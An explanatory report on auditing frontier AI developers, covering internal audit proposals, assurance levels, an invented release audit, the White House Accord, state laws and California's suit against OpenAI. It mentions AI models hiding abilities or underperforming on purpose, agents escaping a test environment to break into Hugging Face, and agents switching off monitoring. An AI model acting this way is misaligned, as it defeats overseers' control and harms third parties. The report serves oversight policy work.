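Most published designs for auditing AI are still proposals. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing how AI components work together, classifies more than 66 percent of the audits it covers as proposals. Over half of the documents it reviews do not specify the auditor's role. The designs for frontier developers give more detail on who should do the audits and what auditors should see, but they too rest mainly on argument and on practice in other industries.

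### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, posted his argument for internal audit in 2023 and published the journal version in 2024. He starts from how hard it is to know what a model can do. Dangerous abilities can appear unplanned and sometimes go unnoticed until long after release. Users can get around safeguards, and thieves or imitators can spread a model beyond its developer's control. Methods for estimating these risks are crude compared with those in nuclear power or aviation. Some of a developer's risk management will therefore probably be faulty, and Schuett wants someone to look for the faults deliberately.

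His main example is capability testing. A developer may never test for some dangerous ability, and laboratory results may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in real use. The people who built the model may interpret a worrying score too generously. Most tests also show what a model does but not why, which would make them unreliable if models learned to hide abilities from testers. An auditor could find out which tests other developers run, try to predict later results from earlier ones, and challenge generous interpretations. An auditor with enough technical skill could also test a model for deception.

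Schuett expects the board to benefit as well. In 2023 OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, reportedly because some members felt he had withheld important information, and board members then had to resign. Schuett admits that it is hard to tell what an internal audit function would have changed.

He also sees internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers. For example, an engineer might believe that a model shows signs of seeking power, but her research lead threatens to fire her for speaking up. She could go to the auditors without revealing secrets outside the company. They do not work for that lead and can take the case to the board.

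Schuett concedes that audits cause friction and that staff may resist them if they fear auditors will find flaws in their work. Executives often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, so he wants outside auditors and testers as well. He also acknowledges that the benefits depend on the individuals involved, and that few candidates know both AI and auditing.

The studies Schuett cites from other industries associate internal audit with better financial results, stronger controls and less fraud. They are limited evidence that internal audit causes these benefits, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit function, so there was no direct evidence to study.

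He would not rely on developers to adopt an internal audit function voluntarily. The first to do so would get good publicity, but no law required one, and it was unclear whether investors or business partners expected it. He also notes a concern from financial auditing that an organisation can gain more from being seen to be audited than from the audit itself. He argues that developers should not "grade their own homework" and that regulation will eventually be necessary. Regulation might require an internal audit function, as rules for European banks do, and that requirement would not amount to a licensing regime.

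### What to audit, and how often

Gomez and colleagues turn the general argument into specific choices about scope, sourcing, frequency and access. They rate many of the options high, medium or low for factors such as cost and disruption. These ratings are judgements based on auditing standards and published research, not measurements of audits at a frontier developer.

An audit can examine the model itself, for example by checking whether capability tests reflect its real behaviour and whether filters block harmful answers. This kind of audit gives the most direct evidence of danger. Gomez and colleagues rate it high on cost and on disruption to releases, and they expect its findings to go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards.

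Audits of the surrounding systems cover access controls, monitoring and incident response. These audits get medium ratings, partly because ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills. Such an audit can show whether the company notices when someone gets past a model's safeguards, but not how often this happens.

Audits of governance examine who makes decisions and whether anyone can override them. They rate low on cost and friction, and their findings stay valid longest. However, a company can have good procedures and poor technical controls. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Developers have a reason to start with governance audits, which are the cheapest, but good paperwork also helps developers most in these audits.

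Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues think annual audits suit governance and stable systems, but not the fastest-changing parts of AI development. They suggest audits every three or six months for the riskiest areas or after a serious incident. An unscheduled review of a narrower question can be finished in six to eight weeks, which is still about half the typical gap between major releases. Automated checks can run all the time, but someone has to maintain them and make sure they work.

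### What auditors need to see

Gomez and colleagues sort evidence into four kinds, following *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural information includes test methods and system documentation. Operational information comes from interviews and incident records, and shows what staff actually do. Technical information includes logs, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

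The later kinds of information are generally more sensitive, but auditors need them to judge whether controls work. With only structural and procedural information, an auditor can say whether a control is well designed but not whether staff follow it. Without technical information, she can say little about the model. If a developer refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to offer only limited assurance and explain what she could not check as a result.

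Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested the value of access experimentally. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's internal workings it could see.

How much deeper access helped depended on the auditor's task. For estimating how differently a model treated two groups, more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access. Access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted the model's answer to a different input. For detecting lies by language models, only the first level of internal access was crucial, and deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

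Two of the three tasks used small models built for the experiment, and none involved documents or interviews. But the results suggest that a developer unwilling to expose a model's internals could sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead. This would be a poor substitute for an auditor who suspects manipulation.

### Who should do the work

A developer can employ its own auditors, outsource the work to a firm, or combine the two through co-sourcing. The ratings below are Gomez and colleagues' judgements of the risks in each arrangement.

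| Arrangement | Weak credibility | Missing expertise | Leaks | Cost and inflexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

In-house auditors know the company and can follow a repair over months or years, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly with established methods, but it may know little about the developer's technology and may want to sell the company consulting work.

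Co-sourcing looks best in the table, partly because the table has no column for coordination. Gomez and colleagues name coordination as its main drawback, since staff can become unsure who is responsible for a finding or must follow it up.

A developer can change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing and had a largely in-house function by 2024.

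### Technical credibility

An auditor who examines a capability test has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the ability, whether the model could have seen the questions during training, and whether it might have underperformed on purpose. If she cannot judge these things herself, she is in the position of NASA's safety staff during Columbia's last flight, who could not challenge the model used to estimate the shuttle's damage.

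In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that auditors need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Some audits also require specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. Few individuals could cover all of this, so an audit needs a team to be technically credible.

Schuett describes two ways to staff an internal audit team. A developer can hire professional auditors and teach them about AI, or hire AI governance experts and teach them to audit. He recommends a mix. Professional auditors probably know how to gather evidence and track findings, but may depend on the evaluation team to explain its tests. Governance experts can question that explanation, but may have less practice in proving what happened.

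Schuett adds that AI tools could help auditors, though the tools would need checking. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a UK Financial Reporting Council review that found none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality.

The developer's own safety team is an obvious place to recruit internal auditors, but someone who moves from that team could end up auditing her own decisions. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period, much like the IIA's 12-month rule. By the time that period ends, her detailed knowledge may be out of date, and she may still have friends on her old team.

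Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving from developer to auditor and from auditor to developer, since an auditor who hopes to work for the developer may also go easy on it. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit. Many AI experts hold such shares, so other members of the team could keep theirs if they disclosed them. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, those who recently left the developer could answer narrow technical questions as subcontractors under a lead auditor who doesn't have the same conflict.

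Co-sourcing, in which outside specialists work alongside internal auditors, lets a company use a recruit's knowledge without having her judge her own work. The head of internal audit could assign a former evaluator to examine access controls she never worked on, and hire an outside specialist to examine the capability tests. The former evaluator could show the specialist where to find the logs, but the specialist would interpret them. The head would still need enough technical knowledge to choose the right specialist and question the findings.

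This works less well if the developer withholds its most sensitive evidence from the specialist. Gomez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could then rely on checklists and written answers, as METR largely did when it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. That reduces the risk of leaks, but outsiders would again be relying on the developer's account, which the specialist was hired to avoid.

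### Outside reviews of safety frameworks

Homewood and colleagues propose compliance reviews, in which an outside assessor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They distinguish these from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework would control the risks. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass a compliance review. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

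The paper compares six kinds of reviewer. It rates the Big Four accounting firms high on managing risk, reviewing compliance and protecting secrets, but low on AI expertise. AI evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research have AI expertise but no experience with compliance reviews, so the paper suggests combining the two.

The proposed reviews differ greatly in depth. In the "comprehensive" version, a Big Four firm works with specialists and uses all four kinds of evidence. The firm reviews the company every 12 months and publishes a summary. The company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. In the "minimalist" version, the firm reads structural documents when the company asks it to. The company announces that a review took place and delays nothing. With the minimalist version, a developer could keep a promise to commission a review while telling the public almost nothing.

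Homewood and colleagues prefer a reviewer that does not sell the developer other services, including model evaluations. Yet they favour evaluation firms as reviewers partly because these firms already have relationships with frontier developers. A developer could use one firm for its release tests and another for its audit, if there are enough qualified firms.

Vague frameworks are also hard to audit. OpenAI's first framework described its risk thresholds as "speculative" and subject to refinement, so a reviewer would struggle to say whether the company had respected them. Homewood and colleagues want developers to state what they will do if a particular condition occurs, and reviewers to point out any commitments too vague to check.

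### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too close to the company to provide credible assurance on its own, so they design their system for outside assessors. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Time | Access and evidence | Example of a conclusion | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
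| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | The auditor's own tests on several model versions, some internal information, interviews with key staff | We found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice, concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, decision records, wider interviews, repeats of some company tests | The company's tests hold up and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs |
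| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, records of computing use, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | The company kept to a computing limit, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Unknown ways of cheating, compromised hardware suppliers |

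At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on the developer's attestations (formal statements that something is true). At AAL-2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that the developer is not actively deceiving them. AAL-4 is the only level at which auditors start from the assumption that the developer might be deceiving them. The level describes the strength of the evidence, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

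The levels are also meant to stop auditors from judging a whole company by one part of it. For example, a developer might protect its public service well but store model weights on poorly secured servers. An auditor who tested only the public service would miss the larger risk that a thief could take the weights and run the model without its public safeguards.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 would be practical by mid-2026, given investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were uncertain about both. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

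Under these designs, an audit's conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them change. The audit report would list the model version and safety settings it covered, and a major change to either would trigger another review. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to require one.

### An invented audit of a release

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of 40 hacking tasks. The evaluation team reports that a new model solved 18, or 45 percent. The release committee approves the model without the extra safeguards, and an internal auditor later examines the decision.

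The auditor begins with the framework, the committee's membership list and the minutes, which show that the right people met and approved the release. With only this structural information, she would report that the company followed its rules.

The test plan and the evaluation report describe how the team counted successes. The software records a failure whenever a task ends without a correct answer, and the plan does not mention tasks that crash. This is a weakness in the method, but the auditor cannot tell from these documents whether any tasks crashed.

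She then interviews the engineer who ran the tests, the launch manager and two committee members separately, and reads the team's messages. The engineer remembers some crashes and says the launch manager decided there was no time to repeat the tasks. The committee members say nobody told them. This operational evidence reveals an omission, but not whether it affected the decision. If the engineer had kept quiet, the auditor might have missed the omission.

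The logs show that six tasks crashed before the model could attempt them, so it had solved 18 of the 34 it tried, or 53 percent. The auditor has the six run again in a secure test environment. The model solves four, bringing its total to 22 out of 40, or 55 percent, so it should have had the extra safeguards. She also checks that the tested model has the same digital fingerprint as the released one, which is one of Gomez and colleagues' example tests.

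She could not have learned from the logs alone who knew about the crashes or why nobody repeated the tasks. The logs could also have disappeared. Gomez and colleagues wrote a sample audit finding in which a company deletes incident data under its normal retention rules before anyone can investigate.

An outside team working at AAL-1 might discover the model's hacking ability through its own tests, but would probably not learn how the committee got the wrong number. At AAL-2, the team would find the crashes if it included the hacking tests in its sample. An AAL-3 team would review the release decision as it happened and could raise the problem before launch. If someone had altered the logs, the auditors might need the tamper-evident records of AAL-4.

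The immediate repair is to add the missing safeguards. The root causes are the rule that counts crashes as failures and a launch schedule that leaves no time to rerun tasks. The company could require the team to report crashed tasks separately and forbid the committee from meeting until someone has rerun them. To test these changes, the auditor could deliberately crash a task during the next evaluation and see whether the committee's meeting is postponed.

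### False comfort

An audit could make people trust a developer that does not deserve it. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers have a reason to please large clients, though they argue that auditors also have reputations to protect. They also acknowledge that employees may hide problems because they fear retaliation or want to protect their pay. They recommend competent reviewers who have no other business with the company, anonymous ways to raise concerns, and protection for whistleblowers.

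Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods, so that developers could not prepare for a fixed list of checks. They also want a non-profit oversight body to inspect auditors under government-approved standards and withdraw their credentials for bad work. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Giving a new body such powers would probably require legislation, so a purely voluntary system would lack this safeguard against audits that give false comfort.

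An international standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, sets rules for organisations that certify how companies manage AI. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, the standard covers these organisations' impartiality but not the evidence they use. A certificate would therefore not show whether the auditor in the invented case had seen the logs.

### Delay

Schuett accepts that audits could delay releases by weeks or months. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws and prompted the company to repeat some of that work. He replies that delays can help developers too. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. This shows that a rushed launch can be expensive, but investors could see those mistakes immediately and might not see a flaw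 in a safety test as quickly.

Homewood and colleagues suggest saving time by appointing one person to coordinate with the reviewers and doing an internal check first. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) estimates that a pilot audit at a frontier developer would take about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from the developer's staff. The staff figure excludes onboarding and setting up access to systems. The pilot would not require the developer to restrict its work in response to the findings. If the estimate is roughly right, long delays would come mainly from fixing what auditors find.

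### Leaks

Every additional person with access to a model's secrets could reveal or steal them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and limiting each person's access. They add that reviewers may find security weaknesses that the company can fix.

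Gomez and colleagues would let general auditors read policies and governance records on normal company systems. Only technical specialists would see model weights or details of security incidents, and they would work in a "clean room" with no outside network connection. Access can also be temporary, as when Apollo Research examined the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models under limits on time and queries.

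Brundage and colleagues hope that encryption will eventually allow tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this approach, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

### Scarce staff

There may not be enough qualified people to do these audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, and letting people without full accreditation do limited technical work. Large accounting firms could also work with small specialist firms, though Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this can make it unclear who is responsible for mistakes. They therefore want one lead auditor to answer for the whole audit. The UK has a roadmap to professionalise third-party AI assurance, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*.

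Training will not help much if developers then hire the people who complete it. INPO competes for nuclear experts by matching industry salaries, but frontier developers also pay many of their staff in shares. To match those offers, an audit firm would have to pay in cash, because its lead auditors could not own shares in the companies they audit.

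## The White House Accord and the laws around it

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

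The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review notes that it carries no penalties and that no federal agency is charged with supervising compliance. Its structure is still close to the IIA's Three Lines Model, with an outside auditor added.

### The four layers

The first layer is internal controls over models during training and deployment. Companies should monitor what a model can do and whether it does what people intend (its alignment) in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

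Under the second layer, an internal team ensures that these controls work as intended and "that any issues are remediated" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Under the third, the company works with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. The committee should also ensure that problems get fixed.

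Both the internal team and the outside auditor check whether controls operate as intended, but not whether those controls are sufficient. Suppose a developer sets its monitoring software to review one in every thousand actions an AI agent takes. An auditor could truthfully report that the software operates as intended, even if an agent could do serious damage in the 999 actions that go unreviewed. Homewood and colleagues would call this a compliance review rather than an adequacy review.

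### Whether the second layer is internal audit

The fourth layer mentions "internal and external auditors", so the drafters probably thought of the second-layer team as internal auditors. The team would also report to independent directors, as an internal audit function should.

The IIA's Standards require more than a reporting line, but the accord does not give the board committee control over the team's budget or over who leads it. A chief executive who disliked the team's findings could replace its head and halve its staff, and the company would still have an internal team that reported to the committee.

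The word "ensure" is also a problem, because a team can ensure a repair by checking it or by making it. Lawyers have read the sentence both ways. National Law Review describes a team that determines whether the company is fixing its problems, while Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe one that fixes them.

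The difference would matter for a fix such as software that blocks any release lacking matching safety tests. If the second-layer team designs the software and then confirms that it works, the team is checking its own work, which the IIA's 12-month rule is meant to prevent. The outside auditor could test the software instead, but only if the company had agreed to include it in the audit.

The signatories also promised to fix "issues" but did not mention root causes, so a developer could repair the immediate damage and report the issue as fixed.

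A company could therefore satisfy the second layer with either a real internal audit function or a compliance team that works for management and sends the directors a quarterly summary. Publishing the team's charter would let outsiders see which one the company has.

### What the accord leaves open

There are no rules on who qualifies as an outside auditor, what makes one independent, or what methods to use. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. A firm might even audit controls it had helped design. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so stricter requirements for assessors could bring her company business. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, has a similar interest. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), he argues that a credible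 market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Their interest doesn't make them wrong, and National Law Review identifies the same gap.

The accord also lets the auditor and the company negotiate access, so anything from a few weeks of tests and interviews to years of continuous monitoring would satisfy it. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to give several outside groups the same access their own safety employees have. The signatories also wanted evaluators to have full control over what they write, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

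Companies do not have to publish the audit reports, so the public may have to accept a developer's word that it passed. They also do not have to take any specific action after a bad finding, such as pausing training or telling the government. The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem, but there is no deadline, so the committee could give managers six months while customers kept using the model.

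The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

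Even a well-paid auditor with full access would work with immature methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the specific settings tested. A report that a control worked during an audit is therefore limited evidence that it will work with a new model or task.

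### Deceptive claims, investors and courts

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company lies about keeping it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, even without a law on AI audits.

The accord gives the FTC little to enforce. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, notes that the signatories "believe" companies "should" have the four layers, wording he considers impossible to falsify. They also wrote that their companies "are committed to doing this", but it would be hard to prove that a company with no auditor yet had been insincere. A later announcement that an independent auditor had tested the company's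 controls would be easier to check, because it would describe a specific event.

Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports that the FTC has cut back on enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that allegedly make false statements about their products' capabilities. A false claim about a safety audit seems closer to the second kind of case, though it concerns the company's conduct more than its product.

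The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has already opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the investigation concerns how they disclosed and contained incidents involving AI agents. The agency plans to demand testimony from executives at OpenAI and Anthropic and from METR, which examined several of the incidents. An outside assessor may therefore have to explain its work to a federal agency even when its contract with the developer keeps the report private.

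However, the law on deception applies mainly to what companies tell people. A developer that says only that it "works with independent evaluators" can easily defend that claim. Because developers have no duty to publish, both the FTC and the public are less able to hold them to account.

Investors can apply similar pressure. A company that sells shares must not mislead buyers about important facts, which could include a serious audit finding. In 2025 an advisory committee recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI, according to Crowell & Moring. That rule would give investors a specific statement to check against the board committee's records.

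The accord might also create legal trouble for companies that follow it. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Oil companies raised the same antitrust concern about creating a version of INPO for offshore drilling.

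### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The suit centres on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

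International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out the two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by allowing agents into other organisations' systems. The second is that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance because the potential harm outweighed the social value. The complaint states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is a count of incidents OpenAI reported, not of confirmed cyberattacks.

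OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). As of the November coverage, no court had ruled on the allegations.

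Bonta's case relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Another developer's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to publish less, but withholding information also carries a legal risk, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of hiding the extent of the problem and not answering detailed questions.

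The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though the court might count differently. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates. An order to change its operations could give outside checks the legal force they lack under the accord, but it would apply only to OpenAI and come long after the harm.

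### What the laws require

State laws mostly require developers to disclose information. Illinois is the exception, because its law also requires safety audits.

| Law or code | What it does about checking | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires annual independent audits | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor | In force |
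| California SB 813 | Sets up a way to certify independent verification organisations | Signed in 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence | Signed in 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Imposes duties similar to SB 53 | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | Has signatories assign responsibility for assurance | Applies to developers that sign |

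Illinois's audit requirement may take effect before there are people who can carry it out. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the state has ordered an audit by a profession that does not exist. The wait until 2028 gives firms time to train staff but leaves more than a year in which no state law requires an independent audit.

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits of the largest developers. He signed SB 53 the next year as a compromise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 53 requires companies to report only incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. If an auditor discovered that an agent had broken out of a test environment, the company might still have no duty under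 SB 53 to tell the state.

SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors but don't appear to require developers to hire one. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to implement both laws faster. The accord doesn't define "independent", but certified auditors could give the word meaning if the signatories chose to hire them.

Signing the EU's Code is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. This gives a company a reason to keep its promise, and the accord provides no such reason. The company could still assign the assurance work to people who are not independent enough of the line staff.

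### California's November recommendations

Newsom's September order also asked a group of experts to consider stricter rules. One option was to require developers to have an independent verification organisation on site, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. An outside assessor that works inside a developer is called an embedded assessor.

The group's recommendations came out on 18 November and call for independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the governor's summary in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The summary does not specify whether the assessors should be embedded. They would need repeated access to check a model throughout training, but could get it through scheduled visits or remote connections.

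The experts want the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or technical skill. They also want it to consider assigning auditors to developers. This would stop a company from hiring the most lenient firm, even if the company still paid for the audit. An auditor would also have less reason to soften a report in the hope of being hired again.

Two other proposals would give the state some of the powers of a licensing regime. Officials could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Developers would still not need permission to train an ordinary new model. A shutdown order would therefore depend on someone noticing the danger and telling the state. The experts want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

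None of this is law. California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, may have different priorities.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which addresses many of the same subjects as the accord. According to Crowell & Moring, its provisions include internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but thinks oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of events. Without such records, an auditor who arrives after an incident can see only what staff remember or chose to keep.

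The bill has some support from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, backs it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote in September. As of October it had not become law, and the White House favoured self-policing.

### The arguments for and against a voluntary accord

National Law Review makes a practical case for the accord's approach. AI companies know things about their systems that regulators may not, and detailed technical rules could soon be out of date, while a requirement for working controls and independent tests would last longer. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" eventually, so legislators could use the accord as a starting point.

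The accord also made it harder for the Trump administration to dismiss outside safety evaluators. Its officials had distrusted many of them because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). OpenAI has since cited the accord as one reason for its outside assessor programme (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), though it had promised to expand that work before it signed.

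The former CFIUS official thinks a promise is not enough because it leaves commercial incentives unchanged. His committee could accept a security agreement with a company only if the terms were effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord meets none of these conditions without further work. A developer that delays a release after a bad audit could lose customers to one that ignores its auditors, and the accord does nothing to prevent this.

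AI Central objects that the accord suits its signatories. They already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so a law based on the four layers would mainly burden smaller rivals. The objection is plausible if the second layer is read loosely, but a strict reading would probably place some burden on the signatories too, since Schuett found no frontier developer that appeared to have an internal audit function.

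Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to comply with a law, and that assessors then struggle to persuade them to make deeper changes. The managers at Davis-Besse had much the same attitude to the NRC's rules. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, worries more that companies will test models just to reassure the public, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

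## Checking staff inside the AI developers today

A developer that publishes a safety framework usually leaves its own staff to decide whether the company has followed it. Some developers have advisory bodies that give executives an opinion on a planned release. Developers have published more about these advisers than about any internal auditors. Most of the public information predates the White House accord, whose signatories promised to have an internal team ensure that their controls work.

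### Five developers compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a useful cross-check on what developers say about themselves, though the Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The index covers evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies. The table combines the index's findings on five of those companies with Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July.

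| Developer | Known internal check | Who can overrule it, or what is missing | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A responsible scaling officer and a regular internal review | The officer and the chief executive make the final decisions; the policy does not specify who does the review | B |
| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group | The company's leadership can override the group | C |
| Google DeepMind | No executive risk officer or independent audit | It is unclear which body could halt a release without the executives' consent | C- |
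| Meta | A whistleblowing policy | No way of auditing the safety framework | D+ |
| xAI | Risk thresholds in its safety framework | No procedure connects a breached threshold to a release decision | F |

Some of these gaps may be in what the companies publish rather than in what they do. The Future of Life Institute relied on public material and a company survey, which xAI did not return. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has no such team or has never described it. Google's parent company and Meta probably have internal auditors, since internal audit is standard at publicly traded companies. The Institute's findings suggest that those auditors do not cover the AI safety frameworks.

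The Institute wants OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would strengthen the group but not make it an internal audit function, because its members would be reviewing releases they had advised on.

### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is in charge of carrying out the company's policy, a job closer to the first or second line than to internal audit. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, makes sure the policy has enough resources, and decides what unclear wording means. The officer can also receive reports that the company has broken the policy, so an employee who objects to a release might be complaining to the person who approved it.

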